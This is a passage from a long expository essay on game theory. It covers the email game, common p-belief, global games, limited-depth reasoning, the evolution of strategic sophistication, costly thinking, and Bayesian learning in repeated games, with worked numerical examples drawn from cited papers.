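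Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, prove that this fragility is very general. An action is rationalizable if a rational player could choose it under some chain of beliefs in which everyone is rational. Heads and tails are both rationalizable in matching pennies, as are attacking and holding back when the enemy's weakness is common knowledge. They show that for any rationalizable action, an arbitrarily small change in the player's beliefs can make it her only rationalizable action, and that it remains so under further small changes. So for any rule that chooses among several equilibria, there is a nearby situation in which the rule's choice is wrong.

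The theorem applies to games with finitely many players and actions, where the original model of what the players believe is also finite. For each action, the possible payoffs must include a case in which that action is strictly dominant, as holding back is when the enemy is strong. Two sets of beliefs count as close if they nearly agree on the first k orders for some large k, even if they differ at higher orders.

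Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate the theorem with two versions of the email game. In both, messages go missing half the time, and under the actual payoffs a general should attack if the other will attack with probability above three-fifths. The versions differ in the other payoffs the generals consider possible. In the first, attacking would be a mistake under those payoffs, and everyone holds back, as in Rubinstein's game. In the second, the enemy would be so weak that either general should attack alone. Colin, having received nothing, thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the enemy is this weak and Rowena is attacking, so he attacks. Rowena, having had no reply, thinks there is a two-thirds chance that Colin has received nothing and is attacking, so she attacks too. The same induction leads everyone to attack. After many messages, the generals in the two versions agree about the payoffs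 and about each other's beliefs up to a very high order, but do opposite things.

How alarming this is depends on which changes in belief seem realistic. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, argues that the richness condition is unnecessarily demanding in many settings, because it essentially drops every assumption of common knowledge about payoffs. Another objection is that the generals initially think a strong enemy is as likely as a weak one, which is hardly a small departure from certainty. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris reach a different conclusion by requiring the prior probabilities to be close as well. Under that requirement, a small change can still rule out the joint attack but not holding back. Weinstein and Yildiz reply that many real situations never had an earlier stage with agreed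 probabilities, and that an observer can learn only the first few orders of anyone's beliefs. Their reply seems right for two strangers, but less convincing when the players or their designers have agreed on how to exchange information.

### Common p-belief

The email game is a paradox only if a hundred layers of knowledge count as nearly common knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed another way to measure closeness to common knowledge. They kept infinitely many layers but replaced certainty at each layer with a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief if every player believes it with probability at least p, every player believes with probability at least p that all the players believe it this strongly, and so on. When p is 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

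They also gave an equivalent definition that doesn't require checking infinitely many layers of belief. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief if some p-evident event has happened, and everyone believes the fact with probability at least p whenever that event happens.

Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, a set of lecture slides on their article, connects the definition to a simple coordination game. The safe action pays 0. The risky action pays 1 − p if the other player also takes it and −p if not. A player who thinks the other will take the risk with probability q expects

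q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

from taking it herself, so she should do so if q is at least p. If the players aren't certain that these are the payoffs, and the safe action is dominant otherwise, they can both take the risk in equilibrium exactly when the payoffs are common p-belief. The generals' payoffs of 1 and −2 are this game with p equal to two-thirds and everything multiplied by three, so they need the enemy's weakness to be common two-thirds-belief. The email exchange never gets them there. It doesn't even produce common one-half-belief, because a general who hears nothing more always thinks it more likely than not that the last message he or she sent went missing.

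Simpler communication can make coordination easier. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* adds a mediator who keeps the two players equally well informed, and shows that they can then take the risky action if messages are reliable enough. Suppose that when the enemy is weak, a mediator sends each general one message, each message has a 1% chance of going missing, and nobody confirms anything. A general who receives a message is 99% sure that the other has received one too. The event that both have received their messages is therefore 0.99-evident, and they can attack together even though neither knows that the other knows the enemy is weak. A few rounds of email would give them more layers of knowledge, but the automatic confirmations would prevent coordination, because silence after a confirmation is evidence that it went missing.

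Strict equilibria are also robust by this measure. According to Oyama's slides, if the payoffs are almost certain to be common p-belief, with p close to 1, the players have an equilibrium in which they almost always play as they would under common knowledge. This is reassuring for agents who can design their own communication, but an outsider can't verify common p-belief by asking about the first few orders of belief.

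### Using noise to select an equilibrium

Uncertainty about payoffs can also help by reducing several equilibria to one. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) studied what they called global games, in which each player observes the payoffs with a small private error. In their best-known example, an attack pays θ if both players attack and θ − 1 if only one does, while holding back pays 0. If θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, attacking together and holding back together are both equilibria.

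Suppose that Rowena and Colin each see only an estimate of θ with a small error. If Rowena's estimate is below 0, she holds back, because even a joint attack would lose. If it is exactly 0, she thinks there is about an even chance that Colin's estimate is below 0 and he is holding back, so she expects at most −½ from attacking. She therefore holds back at 0 and slightly above it. Colin reasons the same way, so the region in which both hold back grows until it reaches ½, where an even chance that the other attacks is just enough to justify attacking. By the same argument, a player with an estimate above 1 attacks, and the region in which both attack extends down to ½. Rational players therefore attack when their estimates are above ½ and hold back when they are below it.

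Noise selects the action a player should choose if she thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had earlier called the corresponding equilibrium risk-dominant. In Rubinstein's game, attacking is worthwhile only with at least a two-thirds chance of support, so holding back is risk-dominant and private noise would produce the same outcome as the email exchange.

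This selection depends on the kind of noise. Weinstein and Yildiz describe an example by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin in which the players also see a public signal. Everyone holds back if the public signal is bad enough and attacks if it is good enough, even though the private signals are much more accurate. Each player relies on the public signal because she knows the other has seen it too.

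Economists have applied the theory to speculative attacks on currencies, where selling pays off only if enough other traders sell. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested it on 345 students in groups of 15. Each student repeatedly chose between a safe payment of 20 or 50 points and a risky action that paid Y points if enough of the group took it and nothing otherwise. The number needed fell as Y rose, and in most sessions it was nine when Y was 44. Some groups saw Y itself, while in others each student saw a private estimate within 10 points of it.

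Many thresholds are possible in equilibrium when information is public, but only one is possible when it is private. The table shows the value of Y above which the risky action succeeded in the more common version of the game.

| Safe payment | Lowest threshold possible with public information | Predicted with private information | Observed with public information | Observed with private information |
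|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 66.0 | 52.8 | 54.7 |

The theory did well when the safe payment was 20, but people took the risk much more readily than it predicts when the payment was 50. Across all the sessions, public information lowered the threshold by only about 2.5 points, and groups with public information were no less predictable than the others. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), also reports only small differences in behaviour. So whether the game had one equilibrium or many seems to have had little effect on these students. Heinemann and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that people reason through only about three levels of belief, so telling everyone the same number doesn't make it common knowledge. The students would then be unsure about one another with or without public information, and a threshold is a sensible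 response to that uncertainty.

### Players who stop reasoning

Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real generals would hold back after many messages, and his explanation was that "human beings do not use mathematical induction when reasoning". Strzalecki formalized this suspicion in a theorem, assuming that each player can reason only a limited number of steps and thinks the others can reason fewer, as in the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models.

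His level-0 generals always attack. A level-1 Rowena attacks whenever the enemy is weak, and a level-1 Colin attacks if he has received a message. If each general thinks the other is exactly one level below, each further level takes the induction one step further. A level-10 Rowena then attacks only if her computer has sent at least six messages. However many messages arrive, a general at some higher level would still not attack.

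A cognitive hierarchy can stop the induction completely, so that either general attacks after receiving a single message. Suppose the mean level is 1.5 and 1% of messages go missing. When a level-2 Rowena has had no reply to her first message, she thinks that 40% of generals in Colin's position are at level 0 and would attack even without a message. This raises her estimate of the chance of support from just under 50% to about 70%, so she attacks. At level 3 and above, Rowena holds back in that position because she thinks level-0 generals are rarer. But if Colin has received one message, he knows that most Rowenas would attack with or without his reply, so he attacks at every level. Rowena can then safely attack at every level once she has had a reply.

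Strzalecki proves that some finite number of messages is enough for players at every level of reasoning to attack, provided that even very deep thinkers still assign enough probability to facing someone well below their own level. Up to a third of the players can be unlimited reasoners who know exactly how common they are, and they attack too, because most of the generals they might face are limited. Coordination therefore depends on what players believe about one another's limits. Two unlimited reasoners could attack together if each thought the other was probably limited.

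Limited reasoning leads generals to attack only if level-0 generals are assumed to be likely enough to attack. If level-0 generals never attack, nobody does. If they toss a coin, as level-0 players do in many other models, a level-1 general is too unlikely to have support to risk attacking, and again nobody attacks.

Terri Kneeland (2015) measured how many orders of belief people use in *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality*. In her ring games, each player's payoff depends on her own action and that of the next player round the ring, and the last player has a dominant action. The second-to-last player needs only to believe that the last player is rational. The player before her must also believe that she believes this, and so on. A change in the last player's payoffs should therefore affect only people who reason far enough to reach that player. Kneeland found that 93% of subjects were rational,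 71% also believed that others were, 44% held second-order beliefs in others' rationality, and 22% held beliefs of at least the third order.

On these figures, few people would follow the email induction for more than three or four links, and even that may be an overestimate. In *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2019) had the same people play ring games, guessing games and a new type of game with messages like those in the email game. Some people seemed to reason more deeply in the ring games than in the others, probably because the chain of payoffs suggests the chain of reasoning to players. Cerigioni and colleagues found no evidence that a person's level of reasoning stays the same across games.

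In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) put 802 people in a situation with the same structure as the email game. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They would like to meet in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to the office. Both lose heavily if they go to different places. Someone who arrives at 8:50 has to worry that the other will arrive at 9:00, someone who arrives at 8:40 has to worry about a colleague who arrives at 8:50, and so on back to the earliest possible arrival time. They can rule out a mismatch only by both always going to the office.

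Almost nobody did this. About 90% of those who arrived at 8:40 went to the canteen, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50, and these shares hardly changed over repeated rounds. The 680 participants recruited online started with a $10 bonus and kept $2.36 on average, although both players could have kept $9.80 by always choosing the office. When asked afterwards what time would be safe for meeting in the canteen, fewer than 4% of participants correctly answered that no time was safe.

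Despite these losses, each person may still have chosen well given what the others did. Unlike a general who holds back, someone who goes to the office alone also loses from the mismatch. A person who arrived at 8:40 would have found the other in the canteen roughly three times in four, so going to the office alone would usually have made things worse. To do better, both had to change at once, and they had no way to agree to do that.

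People may come closer to Rubinstein's prediction with practice. Strzalecki describes a laboratory version of the email game, reported by Colin Camerer in 2003, in which people played repeatedly with changing partners. In the early rounds very few held back from attacking, and nobody did after six or more messages. But as they played, people wanted more messages before attacking, until they wanted more than the experiment allowed and coordination became impossible. The cap makes this formally a different game, since a general who has sent the last permitted message expects no reply and learns nothing from silence. Strzalecki suggests that the players had either revised their views of one another or begun to reason further themselves.

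## Populations in which modelling others has a cost

As people practised the email game, they held back more and more, perhaps because they had begun to reason further. If further reasoning usually led to better results, imitation or natural selection should make a population reason ever more deeply. Some biologists think human intelligence grew in roughly this way, because our ancestors had to outwit one another (the "social brain" hypothesis). But thinking takes a lot of energy. Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, cites an estimate that the human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy at rest. An extra step of reasoning also helps only if it leads to a better choice, and among near-peers it often doesn't.

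### An illustration with three types

The following population is an illustration with invented costs. Its members meet in random pairs to play matching pennies for a prize of 1. In each game, one player is chosen at random to win if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Predictable players always show the same side and pay nothing. Randomisers pay 0.1 to toss a coin that nobody can predict. Modellers pay 0.2 to work out what an opponent will do, so they always beat predictable players. In every other pairing, each player wins half the time on average, including when two modellers meet, since neither can out-predict the other.

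If p is the share of predictable players and m the share of modellers, the average payoffs are:

- predictable players: 0.5 − 0.5m
- randomisers: 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4
- modellers: 0.5 + 0.5p − 0.2 = 0.3 + 0.5p

All three types earn the same when p and m are both 0.2. With 20% predictable players, 60% randomisers and 20% modellers, everyone earns 0.4 and nobody would gain by changing type.

To see whether the population gets there, suppose it follows replicator dynamics, the standard model of evolution in games. Each type's share changes at a percentage rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. If the population starts with 40% predictable players, 50% randomisers and 10% modellers, it cycles through the following states in order.

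| Predictable | Randomisers | Modellers | Predictable players earn | Randomisers earn | Modellers earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 31.5% | 37% | 31.5% | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Modellers spread while there are plenty of predictable players to beat. Once predictable players become rare, modellers are burdened with a skill they can seldom use, and randomisers do better. When modellers become rare too, randomisers are held back by protection they hardly need, so predictable players return.

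The population never spirals in towards the equilibrium, because the quantity p·r³·m, where r is the share of randomisers, stays constant. Its percentage growth rate is the growth rate of p, plus three times that of r, plus that of m. If the average payoff is a, this is

(0.5 − 0.5m − a) + 3(0.4 − a) + (0.3 + 0.5p − a) = 2 + 0.5p − 0.5m − 5a.

The average payoff is 0.5 minus the average cost, or 0.4 + 0.1p − 0.1m, so the quantity's growth rate is zero. The quantity is largest at the equilibrium, where it equals 0.00864. A population that starts elsewhere has a smaller value that never changes, so it circles the equilibrium forever, though its shares average 20%, 60% and 20% over a full circuit. If the population changes once per generation instead of continuously, it overshoots a little each time and spirals outwards.

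The equilibrium therefore exists, but the population doesn't reach it. Unexpectedly, the equilibrium share of modellers, m, depends only on the cost of randomising, because predictable players do as well as randomisers when 0.5m equals that cost. If the cost of modelling fell from 0.2 to 0.15, the equilibrium share of modellers would stay at 20% and the share of predictable players would fall to 10%. Modelling and randomising leave the group worse off, because a population of predictable players would earn 0.5 each.

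### When shallow reasoners survive

In *Evolution of Smart-n Players* (1991, published in a journal in 1993), Stahl asked whether evolution would produce the super-intelligent players that game theory usually assumes. Stahl's simplest players are born with one fixed action. Smart-1 players know how common each kind of fixed player is, and choose an action that is a best response to some belief consistent with this. Smart-2 players can also predict smart-1 players, and so on for higher levels. No smart player can predict others at their own level. The population plays the same game repeatedly, and types with higher payoffs become more common.

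Actions that aren't rationalizable die out. But if the population's behaviour settles, every level survives, including the fixed players, because a player born with the right action earns as much as one who worked it out. As Stahl puts it, "being right is just as good as being smart". These results assume that thinking has no cost. If the cost of each further level keeps rising until it exceeds the most a player could win, levels above some limit die out.

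Playing a single game forever favours players with a fixed action, since the action they inherit may be right in one game and wrong in the next. Mohlin therefore treats the level of reasoning as the inherited trait, so players bring the same level to games they have never seen. They form beliefs as in the cognitive hierarchy, and again nothing is deducted from their payoffs for thinking. How well deep reasoners do depends on the kind of game.

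In coordination games, every level above 0 makes the same choice, so only level 0 dies out. In games such as hawk–dove, where each player wants to do the opposite of the other, no population with a single level is stable. Different levels coexist, and their combined behaviour matches the mixed equilibrium.

Deeper reasoners do better in what Mohlin calls Machiavellian games, where the best reply to almost any action is a slightly more cunning one. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, two players each claim an amount between 0 and 200. If the claims are equal, each player receives that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, but whoever made it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. A level-1 player claims 196, which is a best reply to a random claim. Deeper reasoners undercut her, and if the population includes players who can reason all the way down to the equilibrium at 0, only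 those players survive.

That result requires levels to be hidden. Mohlin also considers players who can recognise anyone at a lower level and who play the equilibrium when they meet an equal. Two level-2 players then claim 0 and get nothing. A level-2 player who meets a level-1 player claims 195 and gets 197, but the level-1 player still gets 193. When almost everyone is at level 2, the rare level-1 player therefore does far better than the rest. No level above 0 can disappear for good, because players of a missing level could successfully return.

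Mohlin (2012), in *Evolution of theories of mind*, finds that low and high levels of reasoning also coexist under plausible conditions when players follow the level-k model. He even constructs a game, solvable by eliminating dominated actions, in which 79% of the population can end up choosing at random. The random players survive only because every other player assumes that nobody else reasons as far as she does. When Mohlin adds a type with correct beliefs about everyone, including others of her own type, and players cannot see one another's levels, behaviour always converges to a Nash equilibrium. But the new type has to solve a fixed-point problem, and Mohlin doubts that evolution would produce such players in small steps.

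Simulations suggest that deeper modelling brings quickly diminishing returns, even in competitive games. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* compares players in four such games. Those who model their opponent, or their opponent's model of them, clearly beat simpler players, but a third layer of modelling adds little.

The depth of reasoning may also matter less in the long run than in the short run. Nax and Newton (2021), in *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, study players who revise their strategies from time to time and occasionally make mistakes. Mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. A level-1 player responds to what the others are doing now, a level-2 player to what level-1 players would do next, and so on. Levels strongly affect behaviour in the short run. But if the game has an equilibrium that is risk-dominant in a suitably general sense, then in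 the long run the population spends most of its time at that equilibrium, whatever the players' levels.

### Knowing what others want

The strongest evolutionary case for modelling others comes from games that keep changing. In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (2014; final version 2016), Robalino and Robson consider players who move in turn and see all earlier moves. The tree of moves stays the same, but the outcomes at its ends vary from round to round, and new outcomes keep appearing. Players know their own preferences but not those of others. Naive players treat every unfamiliar situation as completely new. Sophisticated players infer others' preferences from their choices and use what they learn in unfamiliar situations.

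Sophisticated players have much less to learn than naive players. In the simplest case, two players have two actions each, so the game tree has four endpoints. With n outcomes available, there are about n⁴ possible games, but only about n² pairs of outcomes that the second player could rank. If the population plays about n^α rounds between new outcomes, it plays roughly n^(α+1) rounds in total. Sophisticated players then have time to learn nearly all the rankings if α is above 1, while naive players still find almost every game unfamiliar if α is below 3. Between these limits, the sophisticated players who make the best use of what they know take over the population, even if thinking slightly lowers their payoff in every game. With A actions at each move, the upper limit becomes A² − 1.

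This answers Stahl's objection, since no fixed rule can be right in every new game. Costs may also matter less than they seem to, because an inflexible player needs many separate rules. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that one sophisticated strategy that works across many interactions can have a lower complexity cost than a collection of simple ones.

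But the result doesn't show that near-peers should model each other ever more deeply. The players move in turn, so each can reason backwards from the last mover, who has no need to predict anyone. This keeps the reasoning from becoming circular. The players also belong to large populations and meet at random, so nobody gains by hiding her preferences. Two near-peers who expected to meet again might well try to mislead each other.

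### Foresight and deception

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player benefits from learning slightly earlier than the other player when the game will end. Heller (2015), in *Three steps ahead*, asks why this doesn't start an arms race in foresight. In his model the game has a random length, and a player with foresight k learns when it will end k rounds in advance. Each player also has a probability q of recognising the other's foresight. Suppose that each player gets 5 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, that a lone defector gets 6 and the other player 0, and that nothing is deducted from these payoffs for having foresight.

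When q is between about 0.31 and 0.8 and the game is long enough on average, players who look one step ahead and players who look three steps ahead can coexist in a stable population. All of them cooperate until they know when the game will end. The one-step players defect only in the last round. The three-step players defect in the last two rounds, or in the last three if they recognise another three-step player.

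A three-step player gains 1 by defecting against a one-step player in the second-last round. But when two three-step players recognise each other, they lose a round of cooperation, which is worth 4 more to each of them than mutual defection. The two types do equally well when the share of three-step players is 1/(4q), which is half the population if q is 0.5 and a third if q is 0.75.

Looking four steps ahead brings no further gain. If q is 0.5, defecting against a three-step player in the fourth-last round gains 1 immediately but gives up an even chance of his cooperation in the next round, which is worth 5, so the expected loss is 2.5. If players nearly always recognise each other, this restraint disappears and the arms race resumes. If they almost never do, one-step players benefit too little from being recognised.

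Heller proves that, with these payoffs, any stable population that starts by cooperating behaves in the same way as this one. But a population of one-step players who always defect is also stable. Foresight in this model means advance notice of when the game will end, so the result bears only indirectly on how far players reason about each other.

In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2014) let both the ability to deceive and players' preferences evolve. Players differ in cognitive level, and higher levels cost more. A player at a higher level sees exactly what a lower-level opponent wants and can make him believe anything about what she will do. Players at the same level see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium given those preferences.

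Heller and Mohlin prove that even when players can deceive each other, a population can be stable only if every pair plays efficiently, meaning that it gets the highest possible total payoff. The only exceptions are games with special coincidences among the payoffs. If the most sophisticated players played inefficiently with each other, a mutant at the same level could copy their behaviour towards everyone else but cooperate efficiently with other mutants. The mutant would then earn more than they do and spread.

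The theorem doesn't guarantee that a stable population exists. The efficient action must also be a best response to itself, which rules out the prisoner's dilemma. When the efficient action is a strict equilibrium, a population in which everyone stays at the lowest level is stable. If the cost of the next level is low enough, this population is essentially the only stable one. Rock-paper-scissors is one of the exceptions, because different levels can coexist in it. Higher levels beat lower ones but bear higher costs.

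Inefficient equilibria can also be stable if players at the same level can't see each other's preferences. For near-peers, the ability to read each other may therefore matter more than the ability to deceive a weaker player.

A player can even benefit from a false model. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) describes newcomers who believe that results depend only on their own actions. As they learn from experience, they can end up behaving as if they had committed to the best strategy against opponents who adapt to them. In games where being predictable is an advantage, such newcomers can invade a population whose model is correct.

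### Paying for thought within a game

Evolutionary models usually treat the ability to think as something players inherit. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2015), Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass make it part of each player's strategy. Players choose programs, and each player's payoff depends on both the outcome of the game and the complexity of her program.

Suppose that two players choose programs for rock-paper-scissors. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A program that always makes the same move costs 1, and a program that randomises costs 2. If Colin randomises equally among the three moves, every move gives Rowena an average of 0, so she can save 1 by always playing rock. If he randomises unequally, some fixed move does at least as well for her as randomising, and again saves her 1. So neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both make fixed moves, at least one of them would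 do better by switching to another move, so the game has no equilibrium.

Nash's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that a mixed strategy's payoff is the weighted average of its pure strategies' payoffs, with no added cost for randomising. Halpern and Pass show that an equilibrium exists when players choose from finitely many programs and randomising has no cost. Each program then works like an action in an ordinary finite game, with its cost subtracted from the payoffs, so Nash's proof applies.

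The three-type population has an equilibrium for the same reason, even though tossing a coin lowers its randomisers' payoffs. Random pairing makes each player uncertain about which type she will meet next, without lowering anyone's payoff. Two isolated players who could create uncertainty only by lowering their own payoffs would not have this advantage.

Deducting points for thinking can also create an equilibrium. Suppose Rowena and Colin play 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and a lone defector gets 5. Both play tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Without a deduction for thinking, both should defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. But Rowena has to count the rounds to know which is the last. If each round matters 10%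 less than the one before, defecting at the end is worth only about 0.01 points to her at the start. If the deduction for counting is larger than that, she does better to stay with tit-for-tat, and so does Colin. Halpern and Pass use this kind of argument to explain why people cooperate in games with a known end.

### When thinking encourages more thinking

Alaoui and Penta found that people reason further when they think their opponent is more sophisticated. Two near-peers could therefore both think hard because each expects the other to, or both think little because they expect little thought from each other. Pavan and Tirole (2026), in *Expectation Conformity in Strategic Cognition*, work out when this can happen. In their "cognitive games", players privately choose how much to find out, or how much to reveal to others, and then choose their actions.

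Suppose that Rowena and Colin can each learn a little or a lot. Rowena's decision depends on how much she would gain from learning a lot, before subtracting the cost. Expectation conformity holds for her if

gain when both learn a lot and expect this of each other ≥ gain when both learn a little and expect this of each other.

For both situations to be equilibria, her extra cost of learning a lot must lie between these two gains, so that learning a lot is worthwhile in the first situation but not in the second. The same must be true of Colin. Pavan and Tirole show that some costs will make both situations equilibria if and only if expectation conformity holds for both players. If it fails for at least one player in every pair of possible situations, the game has at most one equilibrium, whatever the costs.

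Expectation conformity can arise in two ways. Rowena may gain more from learning because Colin expects her to learn and acts accordingly, or because Colin himself has learned more. A small case of the model shows both effects. Rowena and Colin each guess an unknown number with a variance of 1. Each loses half the squared distance between their own guess and the number, plus half the squared distance between the two guesses. Each can buy a private reading of the number, with an error variance of 1.

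| Colin's situation | What a reading is worth to Rowena |
|---|---|
| He has no reading | 0.125 |
| He has a reading but thinks she doesn't | 0.195 |
| He has a reading and thinks she does too | 0.222 |

If Colin has a reading, he moves his guess towards the number, so Rowena needs to know more to stay close to him. If he also expects her to have a reading, he relies more on his own, which makes hers even more valuable. If a reading costs 0.15, it is an equilibrium for both players to buy one, and also for neither to.

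This changes if the players want their guesses to differ. Suppose each loses 1.5 times the squared distance between their guess and the number, but gains half the squared distance between the two guesses. A reading is worth 1.125 to Rowena if Colin has none, but only 0.72 if both have one and know it. There can't be one equilibrium in which both learn a lot and another in which both learn little. If a reading costs 1, exactly one of them buys it, and it could be either. Pavan and Tirole find a similar contrast when players choose how much of their own information to share. Players who want to match each other can have both an equilibrium with a lot of sharing and one with little, while players who want to differ have at most one equilibrium in which both share equally.

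In a purely competitive game between two players, such as matching pennies, thinking can't reinforce itself in this way. Pavan and Tirole prove that if one player's gain from thinking harder rises between two situations, the other's must fall by at least as much. The game can still have several equilibria, but only if each player is indifferent between the levels of thinking she uses in them.

Even so, one of those equilibria can be much worse than another. Suppose Rowena and Colin each bet on which of two equally likely events will happen. A correct bet wins 1 from the other player and a wrong one loses 1. Either player can pay 1 to find out the answer, which raises their expected winnings by 1 whatever the other does. If neither pays, each expects 0. If both pay, their winnings cancel out and each ends up with −1. Pavan and Tirole call the second equilibrium a "cognitive trap", because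 neither player can do better by stopping alone.

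## Two Bayesian learners playing matching pennies

A player who meets a new opponent in every game can learn about the population but not about any one member of it. Suppose instead that Rowena and Colin play matching pennies against each other once a day, indefinitely. Rowena wins 1 when the coins match, and Colin wins 1 when they differ. Each can study the other's past moves and knows that the other can do the same.

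A Bayesian player starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each strategy the opponent might be using. A strategy for the repeated game gives the chance of playing heads after every possible record of earlier rounds. After each round, the player shifts probability towards the strategies that made the observed move more likely, then chooses a best response to her new belief.

This can go wrong almost at once. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1996, a working paper whose final version appeared in 1997) considers players who think the opponent either tosses a fair coin every round, always shows heads or always shows tails. Suppose Rowena and Colin both start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for these strategies. Each expects heads with probability 55%, so Rowena shows heads, Colin shows tails, and Colin wins. Rowena now expects tails from him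 with probability 72%, and he expects heads from her with probability 77%. Both show tails in the second round, and Rowena wins.

Colin has now seen both sides of Rowena's coin, so the coin toss is the only strategy left on his list. Against a coin toss, all his options are equally good, so he has no reason to stop showing tails. Rowena has seen only tails from him, so she shows tails too and wins every round from then on. If both players repeat their last choice whenever they are indifferent, the winner of the first round always loses the rest. After ten rounds, Rowena is 99.8% sure that Colin always shows tails, while he is still certain that she is tossing a coin.

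Rowena is adapting, but Colin's list contains no strategy that adapts. A longer list doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each player thinks the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Each then estimates the chance of heads as roughly the share of heads seen so far, a rule economists call fictitious play. If both start with a slight lean towards heads, Rowena shows heads once, tails five times, heads nine times and tails 13 times, with each run four rounds longer than the last. Colin's runs last 3, 7, 11 and 15 rounds. Both players' shares of heads approach one half, as in equilibrium, and so do their forecasts. But each player's next move is certain, and an outsider could usually guess it by assuming the current run will continue.

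### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, found a condition under which Bayesian learners avoid such mistakes. Rowena's prior contains a grain of truth if it has the form

prior = α × (Colin's actual strategy) + (1 − α) × (anything else)

with α above 0. She may think his actual strategy very unlikely, as long as she doesn't rule it out. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem also works under a weaker condition called absolute continuity, which requires only that she give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in actual play. If both players' priors meet the condition and both best-respond to their beliefs, play eventually comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, for any ε above 0. Neither player needs to know the other's payoffs.

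The proof begins by showing that forecasts merge with the facts. If Rowena gives Colin's actual strategy a prior probability of 1%, then the probability she gives to any record of play is at least 1% of its true probability. Each bad forecast tends to lower her probability relative to the true one, so she can make only so many. Let q(a) be the true probability of Colin's action a in some round and p(a) her forecast. Then

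expected total over all rounds of Σ_a q(a) ln[q(a)/p(a)] ≤ ln(1/α).

When Colin has two actions, a forecast that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.02 to this total. If α is 1%, the limit is ln 100, or about 4.6, so she can expect to make at most 230 such forecasts, however long they play. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had proved a more general result in 1962 that covers forecasts of the entire future as well as the next round.

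The rest of the proof shows that good forecasts lead to equilibrium. A best response to a nearly correct forecast is nearly a best response to the opponent's actual strategy. If this holds for both players, their strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium.

The players learn only about situations that actually arise. If Rowena never defects in a prisoner's dilemma, she never finds out whether Colin would have punished her, and she may stay wrong about it forever. As Nachbar explains, Kalai and Lehrer deal with this by constructing another pair of strategies, which do what each player expects of the other in the situations that never arise. This pair is an equilibrium and produces nearly the same play. The theorem therefore concerns only what the players do, not whether they are right about what would have happened otherwise.

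### A small class that works

Kalai and Lehrer illustrate the condition with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who uses the grim trigger cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. Their example adds variants that follow the grim trigger for a fixed number of rounds and then defect regardless. Suppose Rowena and Colin each believe the other is using one of these strategies and assign positive probability to every one of them.

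The best response to such a belief always belongs to the same class. Once anyone has defected, the opponent will defect forever, so the best reply is to defect forever too. Until then, a player chooses only when to defect first, and each choice corresponds to one of the strategies in the class. Rowena and Colin therefore each choose a strategy that is on the other's list.

Suppose the payoffs are the same as before (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects) and each round counts for 10% less than the one before. Each player thinks there is a probability of one half that the other will never defect first, one quarter that the other will defect in the first round, one eighth in the second, and so on. Cooperating for as long as the other does is worth 30 if the other never defects first, and so at least 15 on average. Defecting now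 is worth at most 5 + 9 = 14. Both players therefore cooperate, and the probability each assigns to the other never defecting first rises to 67% after one round, 80% after two and 97% after five.

If Colin cares much less about the future, he will defect in the first round. Rowena gave this a probability of one quarter, so she recognises his strategy immediately, and both defect from then on, which is also an equilibrium. The priors guarantee that play settles into an equilibrium, but which one depends on the players' beliefs and patience.

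### Why matching pennies is harder

Coin-tossing is the equilibrium strategy in repeated matching pennies, and a player can easily include it in her prior. If both players tossed coins, any prior that included coin-tossing would contain a grain of truth. But a Bayesian who gives any probability to "always heads" or "always tails" won't toss a coin every round, because she could do better by watching for these patterns and exploiting them. Nachbar points out that the players in his example would both toss coins only if their beliefs were in equilibrium before the first round.

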